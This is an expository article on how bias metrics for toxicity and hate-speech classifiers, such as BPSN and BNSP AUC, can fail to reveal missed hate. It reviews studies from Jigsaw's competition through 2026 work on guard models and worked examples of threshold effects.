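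The high BNSP values are only weak evidence that Perspective missed little hate, because the toxic templates are so blatant. Borkan and colleagues describe the template set as deliberately simple and best at revealing very large discrepancies tied to particular words.

### Real comments

The forum comments are a harder test than the templates. Borkan and colleagues found lower values on the comments and more variation between groups.

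Subgroup and BPSN AUC tended to be lower than BNSP AUC in both versions of the model, for short comments and for comments of all lengths. The team concluded that bias "tends to skew towards toxicity". The bias was strongest for groups that people often attack online, such as black, Jewish and gay people, and weakest for men, Christians and Asian people. The team found this unsurprising, given how people commonly talk about these groups online, but still recommended reporting every metric because "bias can appear in unexpected places".

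The positive AEG fits that conclusion less well. It tended to be below zero, which means toxic comments about identity groups usually scored lower than other toxic comments. Borkan and colleagues list this among the signs of a skew towards toxicity, but by their own definitions it suggests missed hate. The results look more like a mild version of the simulated case with poor separation, with harmless comments about the groups scoring too high and toxic ones too low. BNSP AUC stayed fairly high because most of those toxic comments still scored higher than harmless background comments.

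The retraining helped mainly with comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had concentrated the additional examples. For short comments about gay and lesbian people, the first version gave toxic and harmless comments almost the same range of scores, while the sixth gave the harmless ones lower scores. Results for short comments about black and Asian people did not improve, and Jigsaw had added no examples for those groups. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less.

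### Merging the values into one score

With three AUCs for each of many groups, it is hard to say which of two models is better. Jigsaw needed a single ranking for a public competition it held in 2019 on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. According to Jigsaw's slides for the conference Data Council, more than 3,000 teams took part. The competition first merged each AUC across the identity groups with a power mean:

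M(m) = ((1/N) Σₛ mₛᵖ)^(1/p), with p = −5

Here mₛ is the AUC for group s and N is the number of groups, which was nine in the competition. The negative exponent makes low values count for more. If eight groups have a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and one has 0.60, the ordinary average is 0.91, but the power mean is 0.83. The final score gave equal weight to the overall AUC and the three power means:

Score = 0.25 × AUC + 0.25 × M(Subgroup) + 0.25 × M(BPSN) + 0.25 × M(BNSP)

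Wrongful flags and missed toxicity therefore counted equally. But a team could offset a lower BNSP value with an equal gain in BPSN, and the final score wouldn't show it. Borkan and colleagues had warned that single metrics are "likely to obfuscate essential information".

Some researchers who used the competition's data reported only part of the suite. Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, rejected pinned AUC for the reason given above and adopted the power mean. They reported Subgroup and BPSN AUC but not BNSP AUC, because they aimed to reduce false positives. They also reported that, at a threshold of 0.5, their ten models caught only 47% to 59% of the toxic comments in the whole test set, although their overall AUCs were between 0.95 and 0.97.

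The competition is now also used to test AI agents. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024) measures how well agents do machine learning by having them attempt 75 past Kaggle competitions, and the UK government's evaluation library lists this one among the *MLE-bench* tasks.

### HateXplain

The suite spread from toxicity to hate speech largely through HateXplain, a widely reused collection of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, had three crowdworkers label each post as hateful, offensive or normal and name the groups it targeted. For posts that most of them considered hateful or offensive, workers also highlighted the words that justified the label. The researchers trained some models on the labels alone and others on the highlighted words (called rationales) as well. They then computed the three AUCs for ten target communities and merged each with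 the competition's power mean:

| Model | Subgroup | BPSN | BNSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-GRU | 0.654 | 0.623 | 0.659 |
| BiRNN | 0.640 | 0.604 | 0.671 |
| BiRNN with attention | 0.653 | 0.662 | 0.668 |
| BiRNN with attention and rationales | 0.691 | 0.636 | 0.674 |
| BERT | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| BERT with rationales | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |

BERT is a language model pretrained on general text, and the others are older kinds of neural network. BPSN is lower than BNSP for all six models, which agrees with the skew that Borkan and colleagues found, though for one model the difference is only 0.006. Rationales improved every bias metric for BERT, mostly Subgroup and BPSN AUC, but they lowered BPSN from 0.662 to 0.636 for the BiRNN with attention. Mathew and colleagues' statement that rationales improved every bias metric therefore does not hold for both models.

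The metrics in this table do not strictly measure missed hate speech, because Mathew and colleagues merged hateful and offensive posts into one toxic class to compute them. In one of their examples, BERT labelled a post endorsing the extermination of Jews as merely offensive. That is an error on the three-way task, but these metrics don't count it because both labels fall in the toxic class. A model that systematically mistook hate speech for merely offensive speech could therefore still have an excellent BNSP AUC.

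The values for individual communities are also uncertain. Mathew and colleagues included any community that appeared in at least 100 posts and used a tenth of the data for testing, so the smallest might have had only about ten test posts. The power mean gives the lowest values the most influence, and in a small sample a value can be low by chance. The merged figures also hide large differences between communities. The best model's merged Subgroup AUC was about 0.8, but its Subgroup AUC for posts about Asian people was only about 0.7.

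### The metrics in 2026

Researchers still use the suite, but they don't always report the results in a way that separates the two errors. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, used it to test whether storing a language model's weights at lower precision makes the model less fair. They asked each model whether a comment was toxic and used the likelihoods of "Yes" and "No" as a graded score. At full precision, the average of the three merged AUCs was 0.742 for Qwen 2.5, 0.739 for Llama 3.1 and 0.487 for Gemma, which is about as good as guessing. The average doesn't show how much of each model's shortfall came from wrongful flags and how much from missed toxicity.

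*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports a separate AUC for each target group, without BPSN or BNSP. The AUC, averaged over eight language models, was highest for hate speech against LGBTQ+ people (0.69) and lowest for hate speech against women (0.57) and black people (0.58). These figures show that detection is weak and uneven, but not whether the models flag too many or too few posts about a particular group.

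*Bi-Attention HateXplain* (Tchuente Mondjo, 2026) presents a new model that scores 0.734 for Subgroup, 0.724 for BPSN and 0.706 for BNSP on the HateXplain data. Its BPSN score is 0.088 higher than that of the BiRNN with attention and rationales, and its BNSP score is 0.032 higher. BNSP is now the lowest of the three, yet the paper's list of metrics defines BPSN twice and BNSP not at all.

Missed hate was also the larger problem in a test of Brazilian Portuguese models. In *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026) trained a Portuguese version of BERT on Instagram comments from political accounts. Its BNSP AUC (0.937) was lower than its BPSN AUC (0.972), the reverse of the pattern in Perspective and the original HateXplain models. Also training the model on words that experts had highlighted as morally significant raised its accuracy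 slightly but lowered its BNSP AUC to 0.920. Vargas and colleagues describe fairness as stable, and the drop could be due to chance because the test set had only about 700 comments for more than 30 identity terms.

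## The case that missed hate has been neglected

A classifier that misses 10% of the hate against Christians and 30% of the hate against women is biased by the definition Dixon and colleagues started from, even if it never flags a harmless comment, because it performs worse for one group than for another. *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors* (Shah, Wang and colleagues at Meta, 2021) uses the word this way. It reports that models with high overall performance on a large public dataset were 37% less accurate for Black women as a target group and 12% less accurate for immigrants. Accuracy counts both missed hate and wrongly flagged harmless comments, so these figures don't show how much of the shortfall was missed hate.

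Critics who think researchers have neglected missed hate argue that the field accepts this definition but mostly studies wrongful flags.

### What a miss does to its targets

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argue that which error does more harm depends on the task. If a program screens job applicants, a false negative means a qualified woman loses the job. In hate speech detection, they consider both errors harmful to minorities, because false positives censor them and false negatives leave abuse unchecked. They therefore compared groups on both precision and recall, and labelled 10,000 tweets by hand as aimed at men, at women or at neither.

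A classifier that detects hate against some groups less reliably also protects those groups less. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built a suite of short sentences to test two BERT-based models, and found that both misclassified more content directed at some groups, such as women, than at others. They count this among the "critical model weaknesses" for content moderation. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, call it "asymmetrical protection" when a model catches an abusive sentence about one group but misses the same sentence about another.

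Misses can also cause researchers who measure abuse with classifiers to undercount it. Suppose women and Muslims each receive 1,000 hateful posts in a month, and a classifier misses 30% of the posts against women and 10% of those against Muslims. It will count 700 posts against women and 900 against Muslims, so women will seem to face less hate. Wang and Song warn that such studies would systematically under-report misogyny.

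Missed hate is also harder to find than wrongful flags. In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, an auditor can find all 46 wrongful flags by reading the 106 comments the classifier flagged, but has to read the other 894 to find the 20 toxic comments it missed. A writer whose comment disappears may complain, but the people hurt by a missed comment may never learn that a classifier checked it.

### How uneven the misses are

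A model can perform well overall but very differently across groups. Wang and Song tested four language models whose balanced accuracy, the average of recall and one minus the FPR, was above 0.95. On identical hateful sentences, the FNR for women was higher than the average for the other six groups by 8.3 percentage points with Hy4 Preview, 4.4 with DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 with GLM-5.3-Flash. The fourth model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, missed only two hateful sentences about women.

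*PersonaHate* (2026) reports results for Llama Guard 3, an open guard model, on 7,838 labelled texts. F1 is a single score that combines precision and recall, and the FNRs here are one minus the published recall:

| Category | FNR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 14.9% | 94.7% | 89.6% |
| Origin | 17.3% | 93.4% | 87.8% |
| Disability | 18.8% | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| Race | 20.5% | 87.7% | 83.4% |
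| Gender | 22.7% | 92.4% | 84.2% |
| Sexuality | 27.0% | 84.4% | 78.3% |

The model misses hate about sexuality at nearly twice the rate it misses hate about religion. Its flags are also wrong most often for texts about sexuality, so the same groups bear more of both errors. A combined score such as F1 is a poor substitute for the false negative rate. The model's F1 is slightly higher for gender than for race, yet it misses a larger share of the hate about gender.

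Some models miss most of the hate in a test. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Qwen3-4B caught 24% of the hate against Muslims and 52% against LGBTQ+ people, while Gemma 3 27B caught 96% of the hate against LGBTQ+ people and 85% against Jewish people. But a model can raise its recall by flagging more of everything, and Gemma did not have the highest precision for any group.

### Three separate complaints

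The claim that missed hate has been neglected can mean that the standard metrics cannot measure false negatives, that researchers have the metrics but don't report or discuss the results for false negatives, or that the test sets contain too little of the hate that models miss. People often treat these complaints as one, although the evidence for each is different.

The metrics can register false negatives, so the complaint that they cannot is wrong as stated. Dixon and colleagues introduced FNED alongside FPED, and Borkan and colleagues designed BNSP AUC in 2019 to indicate false negatives. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) lists both of these false-negative metrics among the standard ones. An older survey, *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), describes two studies from 2020 that compared how well classifiers detected hate across groups.

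Some researchers do report results on missed hate. Mathew and colleagues made BNSP AUC part of the HateXplain benchmark, and *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) gives all three AUCs, though only as averages over identity terms. *Determination of toxic comments and unintended model bias minimization* (2023) uses a combined score like the one in Jigsaw's competition, with BNSP AUC as one of several components.

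Researchers can use these metrics to measure missed hate, so the complaint that they cannot is wrong. Whether they do measure it, and on what texts, remains an open question.

### What researchers report

Vaidya and colleagues left out BNSP AUC because they aimed to reduce false positives. For the same reason, they considered BPSN AUC a stronger metric than Subgroup AUC, and their training method counted a mistake on a harmless comment that mentioned an identity three times as much as other mistakes. The paper shows how well the models avoid wrongly flagging harmless comments that mention each group, but not how often they miss abuse of that group.

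Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, measured both false positives and false negatives for their own models, but compared them with Perspective only on false positives. For this comparison, they used 1,984 tweets in which members of the US House of Representatives mentioned an identity, and assumed that politicians would not tweet anything toxic. Perspective flagged 10.3% of the tweets and their best model flagged 6.9%. They concluded that their model had outperformed Perspective at reducing identity-driven bias, but doubted that it was the better classifier overall. Under their assumption, the test contained no toxic tweets, so it could not measure missed hate, and a program that flagged nothing would have had the best score.

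The false-negative rates that Reichert and colleagues report also seem to understate the problem. For one neural network trained on the original data, they give a false-negative rate of 8% for comments that mention an identity and 3% for the rest, with false-positive rates of 3% and 1%. A model with error rates that low must have an AUC of at least 0.92 × 0.97, or about 0.89, but they report 0.76. The figures would be consistent if Reichert and colleagues had divided the misses by all comments instead of by the toxic ones. About 15% of the comments that mentioned an identity were toxic, so if the misses were 8% of all such comments, the model missed roughly half of the toxic ones.

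*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes a related mistake. It concludes that its classifier does not lean towards either error because the classifier made 118 false positives and 120 false negatives on 4,000 forum comments. But only 316 of those comments were toxic and 3,684 were harmless, so the classifier missed 38% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the harmless ones.

Other researchers report BNSP AUC without discussing it. In *Detecting Unintended Social Bias in Toxic Language Datasets*, Sahoo, Gupta and Bhattacharyya (2022) trained a model to recognise prejudice in comments, then added 7,219 replies that rebut hate, 4,996 of them about Muslims. For comments mentioning Muslims, BPSN AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.97, the highest of the five groups, while BNSP AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.86, the lowest. The added replies therefore did not worsen the ranking of prejudiced comments about Muslims,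 but they did much more to prevent wrongful flags, a difference Sahoo and colleagues don't mention. Their examples of the original model's bias are all harmless comments that it flagged, such as "Quran is a holy book."

A narrow focus can be legitimate when researchers state it openly. Yee and colleagues write that they are "primarily concerned with false positive bias", and *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) states that its error analysis covers false positives. That paper studied a training method that makes models rely more on identity words, so false positives were the natural thing to check. A narrow focus becomes a problem when many studies make the same choice and readers mistake the results for a general measure of bias.

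Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, come close to saying outright that missed hate has been neglected. They write that earlier work on bias against authors who use African American English (AAE), naming the studies by Xia and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, used the FPR "as the only criteria". Their objection is mainly statistical because, like Xia and colleagues, they had very few harmless AAE tweets to test on. One test set had only about 13 among 502, far too few for a dependable FPR.

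Halevy and colleagues added the FNR and a comparison of how often models flag each dialect. Their reason for using the FNR differs from that of the critics who worry about unprotected groups. If annotators wrongly labelled harmless AAE tweets as toxic, a fairer model would classify those tweets as non-toxic, and its FNR would rise. Their criticism is about bias against people who write in AAE, and it doesn't mean that the AUC metrics ignore abuse of target groups.

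These papers show that researchers sometimes omit or overlook missed hate, but not how often they do so. A broader review, *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?* (2024), found that only a third of the systems it examined came with any discussion of possible biases, limitations or data quality. The neglect of missed hate may therefore be part of a wider tendency not to discuss what can go wrong.

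### What the test sets contain

Even a full report of BNSP AUC reveals little about missed hate if the toxic texts in the test set are easy to recognise. Vaidya and colleagues worried that a model might look fair on harmless comments just by scoring everything lower, so they also tested seven toxic templates with six identity words. The templates included "I hate all [group]" and "I'm going to kill all [group] people one day". Their best model's average score on these sentences was at least 0.80 for every group. On real forum comments, the same model missed 41% of the toxic ones at a threshold of 0.5. Those comments include insults unrelated to identity, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the template scores didn't indicate that the model would miss so many.

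Much of what such templates leave out is implicit hate, which uses no slur or open insult and relies on code, irony or implication. Sahoo and colleagues give the example "I wish gay men would just leave children alone." Its words are mild, but it implies that gay men abuse children. Perspective has a perfect BNSP AUC for "gay" on Dixon and colleagues' templates, but those templates don't test sentences like this one.

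The example comes from the forum comments that Jigsaw used in its competition, so tests on those comments do contain some implied hate. But if the raters missed the implication, the comment is labelled harmless, and a classifier that also misses it is marked correct.

Röttger and colleagues designed *HateCheck* to expose weaknesses that ordinary test sets hide, but only one of its 18 tests of hateful content covers implicit derogation. That test contributes 140 of the 2,563 hateful sentences, or about 5%, and some of them are not subtle ("[group] belong in a zoo"). Perspective missed 15% of the implicit sentences, compared with 1.4% of sentences such as "I hate [group]". Röttger and colleagues left out humour because the people they interviewed disagreed about when a joke is hateful. Because a test needs labels that people agree on, it excludes some of the hate that is hardest to judge.

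Suitable data was scarce when researchers were developing the bias metrics. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) found only one dataset with a separate "implicit" label. *Latent Hatred* (2021) argued that most research had dealt with explicit hate and had failed to address a more pervasive form. It presented a collection of tweets with labels for several kinds of implicit hate and a written explanation of what each hateful tweet implies. It is now one of four datasets that researchers commonly use to test for implicit hate:

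| Dataset | How its makers obtained the texts | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Hatred | Collected tweets | 19,112 tweets, labelled as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Collected social media posts, including from Reddit and Twitter | 150,000 annotations, covering 34,000 implied statements about groups |
| Dynamically Generated Hate Speech | Had people write texts to fool a model, over several rounds | 41,255 texts, 54% hateful |
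| ToxiGen | Generated statements with the language model GPT-3 | 274,186 statements about 13 minorities, about half toxic |

The datasets test different things. Some contain texts written to fool a model, which are hard by design, while ToxiGen's statements reflect what GPT-3 could produce. Published counts of the implicitly hateful tweets in Latent Hatred also differ. *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (2024) gives 4,909, and *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) gives 5,460.

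None of these collections shows what share of all hate is implicit. In *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021), 63% of the hateful tweets were implicit, but the researchers appear to have selected the tweets with keywords such as "caravan" and "illegal", which would affect the share.

Language models still miss much implicit hate. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) compared several ways of prompting a model to detect implicit hate against six groups. The ordinary prompting methods caught between 42% and 59% of it, and a system of cooperating agents caught 75%.

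Missed hate in less selective data fits the same pattern. In *HateDay* (2024), which samples a representative day of Twitter, ambiguous content made up a larger share of the missed hate than of all hate. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, lists as one category of error unfamiliar ways of referring to a group, which word lists also miss.

In *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) distinguish "author bias", in which a model flags harmless posts by marginalised people, from "target bias", in which it misses hate against them. They measured target bias on real posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus because they think synthetic sentences fail to capture bias in real settings.

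Sun and colleagues' results show how hard it is to get firm answers from real posts. Two of their three original models missed hate against women more often than hate against men, and the other missed it less often, but few of the reported differences were statistically significant. Their comparison group for race was white people, who were the target of only 660 posts in the corpus. They also report that the models were significantly more likely to miss hate against Asian people than against Black people, but the published coefficients for one of the three models indicate the opposite.

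## Do the AUC metrics register missed hate?

A classifier can miss most of the hate against one group and still have a perfect BNSP AUC, the metric that Borkan and colleagues designed to indicate false negatives. It can also flag most harmless texts about a group and have a perfect BPSN AUC. Both metrics depend only on the order of the scores, whereas the number of errors also depends on the threshold a site sets.

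### Perfect AUCs with a false-negative rate of 75%

Suppose a classifier gives 16 texts these scores:

| | Harmless texts | Toxic texts |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 |
| Subgroup | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.60 |

Every toxic text scores at least 0.30, and every harmless text scores at most 0.20. Subgroup AUC, BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC each compare four toxic texts with four harmless ones. The toxic text scores higher in all 16 pairs, so all three AUCs are 1.0.

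At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches all four toxic background texts, so the background FNR is 0%. It catches only one of the four toxic subgroup texts, the one at 0.60, so the subgroup FNR is 75%. Other thresholds give very different results, although the FPR is zero for both groups at each of these:

| Threshold | Background FNR | Subgroup FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 75% |
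| 0.65 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 100% |

The positive AEG does reflect the shift because it compares toxic texts with other toxic texts. The background text scores higher in all 16 pairs, so the value is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, the lowest possible. The negative AEG is zero (counting ties as half) because the harmless texts have the same scores in both groups.

However, the AEG doesn't show how many texts a classifier misses. If the toxic subgroup texts scored 0.55, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.65, the positive AEG would still be −0.5, but the classifier would miss none of them at a threshold of 0.5.

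Later researchers have often left out the AEGs, as in Jigsaw's competition score and the HateXplain benchmark. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which presents a way to audit a classifier with fewer queries, measures the disparity between groups as a difference in AUC. To test the method, its researchers biased a model by reversing the training labels of comments about marginalised groups, which produced AUC gaps of about 0.14. The gaps appeared because reversed labels disrupt the model's ranking of comments, which is what AUC measures. In the example above, however, the difference in AUC between the two groups would be zero.

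### The same blind spot for wrongful flags

In another example, the background scores stay the same, the subgroup's toxic texts get the same scores as the background's, and the subgroup's harmless texts rise to 0.40, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65. All three AUCs are again 1.0 because the lowest toxic score is now 0.70 and the highest harmless score is 0.65. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags three of the four harmless subgroup texts (an FPR of 75%) and none of the harmless background texts (an FPR of 0%). The negative AEG is 0.5, its highest possible value.

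Vaidya and colleagues described the main purpose of BPSN AUC as measuring a model's false-positive rate for each identity. This example shows that it cannot measure that rate, and that BNSP AUC cannot measure the false-negative rate either. The criticism that AUC metrics overlook missed hate is correct for misses caused by the choice of threshold, but it applies equally to wrongful flags caused by that choice.

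### When BNSP AUC falls

If R is the score, G⁺ the toxic subgroup texts and D⁻ the harmless background texts, then

BNSP AUC = P(R of a random text in G⁺ > R of a random text in D⁻) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

The value is below 1 only if at least one hateful text about the group scores below, or level with, a harmless background text. Neither the threshold nor the scores of other toxic texts enter the formula. In the first example, lowering all four toxic subgroup scores by the same amount has this effect:

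| Scores lowered by | Toxic subgroup scores | BNSP AUC | Subgroup FNR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.60 | 1.00 | 75% |
| 0.08 | 0.22, 0.27, 0.32, 0.52 | 1.00 | 75% |
| 0.12 | 0.18, 0.23, 0.28, 0.48 | 0.94 | 100% |
| 0.18 | 0.12, 0.17, 0.22, 0.42 | 0.81 | 100% |
| 0.22 | 0.08, 0.13, 0.18, 0.38 | 0.63 | 100% |

BNSP AUC starts to fall once the lowest-scoring toxic subgroup text drops below the harmless background text that scores 0.20. It then keeps falling while the FNR stays at 100%. The FNR can also rise while BNSP AUC stays the same. If the fourth text in the first row scored 0.45 instead of 0.60, the classifier would miss every hateful text about the group at a threshold of 0.5, but BNSP AUC would still be 1.

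A high BNSP AUC does limit the FNR at some thresholds. Let m be the subgroup's FNR and f the background's FPR at the same threshold. Every missed toxic subgroup text scores at or below the threshold, and every flagged harmless background text scores above it, so each pair of these is in the wrong order. Such pairs make up a share m × f of all pairs, which gives

m × f ≤ 1 − BNSP AUC

With a BNSP AUC of 0.98 and a background FPR of 5%, the classifier can miss at most 40% of the hate against the group. With a BNSP AUC of 0.95, which would look good in most published tables, it could miss all of it at the same FPR. The limit is weakest for sites that tolerate few wrongful flags, because a lower background FPR allows a higher miss rate for the same AUC.

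### Equal AUCs with unequal errors

The problem also arises when AUCs are imperfect. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) describes a bank that lends to applicants who score above a threshold. Its false negatives are the creditworthy applicants it turns down. The BNSP AUC is the same for two groups of applicants, but at a threshold of 0.85 the bank turns down 30% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 60% in the other. The FNRs match only at 0.72, where both are 20%, but at that threshold the bank also lends to about a quarter of the people who will not repay.

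Vogel and colleagues explain that two equal AUCs guarantee equal error rates only at some threshold, and nobody knows in advance which one. They propose comparing groups at chosen points instead. For toxic texts, the comparison amounts to

gap(α) = recall for the subgroup at the threshold where background recall is α, minus α

At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier in the worked example catches half of the toxic background texts and none of the toxic subgroup texts, so gap(0.5) is −0.5. A developer who expects to use a certain range of thresholds can check the gap at a few thresholds in that range. If the scores are distributed smoothly enough, small gaps there also limit the gaps at the thresholds in between. Vogel and colleagues advise against requiring equality at every threshold, because that would often ruin the ranking.

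The tests of this idea used court and census records, not text. In the court data, the model predicted who would reoffend. Training it for equal BPSN AUC still left slightly more errors against African Americans in the top quarter of scores, where a court might set its threshold. Adding constraints at specific points in that range almost removed the difference, with little loss in overall AUC, though the loss was more noticeable in the census data.

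Moderation services also show how little a similar AUC reveals about misses. *Lost in Moderation* reports these results for two services that its researchers queried in 2024, on test sets that were half hateful:

| Service | Test texts | AUC | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Forum comments | 0.974 | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Perspective | Forum comments | 0.972 | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Amazon | ToxiGen | 0.792 | 7.2% | 51.9% |
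| Perspective | ToxiGen | 0.829 | 1.2% | 75.4% |

On forum comments, the AUCs are almost the same, but Perspective missed more than twice the share of toxic comments. On ToxiGen's machine-written statements, Perspective ranked the texts better but still missed far more of the hate. These AUCs cover all texts rather than one group, but the BNSP AUC has the same weakness. The researchers noticed that AUC was often higher than accuracy and suspected that threshold settings caused some of the errors.

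Changing a classifier's training data can lower its F1 much more than its AUC. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) retrained a toxicity classifier after deleting every training comment that contained a word from a list of suspect terms. Its AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.95 and its average BNSP AUC from 0.98 to 0.96, but its F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.60. The paper concluded that the model could still rank comments, but that its scores had shifted enough to change its decisions.

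### Averages can hide a badly served group

A merged BNSP AUC of 0.90, calculated with the power mean from Jigsaw's competition, could mean that all nine groups have a value of 0.90, or that eight have 0.97 and the ninth has 0.70. Overall error rates can also hide differences between groups, as the results for women in Wang and Song's tests showed.

The 0.98 that Ghosh and colleagues report is an average over 120 words. They chose only words that appeared in at least ten toxic and ten harmless comments, which favours words that are common in the training data. Their separate examination of Perspective suggests that this selection can leave out insults a classifier misses. A sentence with a Hindi insult scored 0.10, while the same sentence with an English equivalent scored 0.97.

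Even separate results for each group can hide important differences within the group. TensorFlow warns that results for a racial group may look fair when results for race and gender combined do not. Acceptable BNSP AUCs for black people and for women would not rule out poor detection of hate against black women.

### Hate that names no identity

When word lists determine which comments mention a group, hate that refers to the group indirectly stays in the background set. In *Lost in Moderation*, researchers read a sample of the hate that commercial services had missed. Depending on the service, 8% to 15% of the codes they assigned were for unfamiliar or indirect references to the target. Human labels help only with the comments that have them, and most comments in Borkan and colleagues' collection have no identity labels, so hate in those comments cannot contribute to any group's BNSP AUC.

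Hateful texts wrongly placed in the background can also distort the results. Suppose the worked example has one more hateful text about the subgroup, with a score of 0.12, and a word list wrongly assigns it to the background. BNSP AUC stays at 1.0 because it includes no toxic background texts. BPSN AUC falls to 0.90 because the new text scores lower than two of the four harmless subgroup texts. The classifier's failure to detect a hateful text therefore lowers the metric used to detect wrongful flags.

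### Equal treatment at a low level

If the classifier gave the toxic background texts the same low scores as the toxic subgroup texts (0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.60), all three AUCs would be 1.0 and both AEGs would be zero. At a threshold of 0.5, it would miss 75% of the toxic texts in each group but still satisfy equalised odds. The *HateCheck* tests found a real case in SiftNinja, a commercial classifier that caught very little hate against any group. Metrics that compare groups therefore need to appear alongside the overall FNR.

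### Can a site tune the threshold later?

Defenders of the AUC metrics can blame a bad threshold on the site rather than the model. In the worked example, a site that used 0.25 would make no errors for either group. They are right whenever the three AUCs and the background's own AUC are all 1, because every toxic text then scores higher than every harmless one and a single threshold can separate them. Someone choosing a model before knowing how sites will use it has good reason to ask whether such a threshold exists.

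Someone still has to find that threshold, and a deployed system usually applies one threshold to every text. In the example, any threshold from 0.20 up to just below 0.70 classifies every background text correctly, so a developer who checked only those texts would have no reason to choose 0.25 over 0.5. Checking all texts together helps little when the group is small. Of the 450,000 comments with identity labels in Borkan and colleagues' collection, 2,499 mention transgender people, and about 530 of those are toxic. If 8% of the 450,000 are toxic, as in the full collection, missing 75% of those 530 would add only about one percentage point to the overall FNR.

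Customers also get little help choosing a threshold. *Lost in Moderation* found that Perspective offered some guidance, while the other services left the choice to the customer. It describes how a site with few resources may set a threshold and automatically delete whatever scores above it. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) argues that evaluations centred on BPSN and BNSP AUC are misleading, because a model's biases turn into unequal decisions at a fixed threshold.

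Developers may also tune a model in a way that increases misses. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes Polish safety classifiers whose developers recalibrated them to reduce wrongful flags. The developers achieved their aim, an FPR below 1% on real user prompts. But on a test set made up almost entirely of toxic texts, recall dropped by 4 to 15 percentage points, to 55.7% for one model, which therefore missed 44% of the toxic texts. AUC remained between 0.959 and 0.980 across all versions, so it did not reflect these misses.

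A site could use separate thresholds, such as 0.25 for texts about the subgroup and 0.5 for the rest. It would first need to recognise which texts are about the subgroup, and would probably fail on the indirect references that classifiers already miss. Realistic scores for hateful and harmless texts overlap, so a lower threshold would also flag more harmless texts about the group.

Some systems offer no useful threshold to tune. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compares moderation systems on recall, FPR and F1 because many commercial ones don't provide scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model for images and text that writes out its reasoning before deciding. Its score was practically 0 or 1 for 99.8% of inputs. Limiting wrongful flags to 1% of harmless inputs reduced the model's recall to about a tenth of its original level.

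### How to compare false-negative rates

FNRs measure how much hate a classifier misses at a given threshold, which AUCs cannot do, but they can be just as misleading when used to compare models. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-14B both have an AUC of 0.71 for hate against Jewish people. At a threshold of 0.5, Gemma misses 15% of this hate and Qwen misses 48%. Because half of the test texts are hateful, the published precision and recall imply FPRs of about 54% for Gemma and 22% for Qwen. Gemma therefore has a lower FNR because it flags more texts overall, not because it is better at distinguishing hateful texts from the rest.

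A low FPR by itself is no better as evidence. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), 72.3% of the HateXplain posts that one model flagged were hateful or offensive, but it caught only 6.1% of all such posts. It flagged many more posts when prompted differently. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), general chat models flagged an average of 32.9% of harmless texts. All four dedicated guard models flagged a smaller share, but some could miss more of the harmful texts.

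Researchers can fairly compare models at their stated thresholds, which is how customers receive them, if they report the FPR next to the FNR. If one model has lower rates on both, it is better at those settings. If one has a lower FNR and the other a lower FPR, the comparison doesn't show which model detects hate better.

Researchers can compare how much hate the models miss by first matching their FPRs. They choose an acceptable rate, such as 5% of all harmless texts, find the threshold at which each model reaches it, and compare the FNRs for each group at those thresholds. Each model should keep one threshold for all groups. Matching the FPR separately within each group would require group-specific thresholds, which few sites use, and could hide the disparity the test is meant to find.

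*Gate AI* (2026), a company's evaluation of security filters for language models, compares filters at matched false positive rates because competitors publish results at very different settings. It acknowledges that choosing a threshold on the same texts used for the final results makes those results look slightly too good. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the threshold on separate data.

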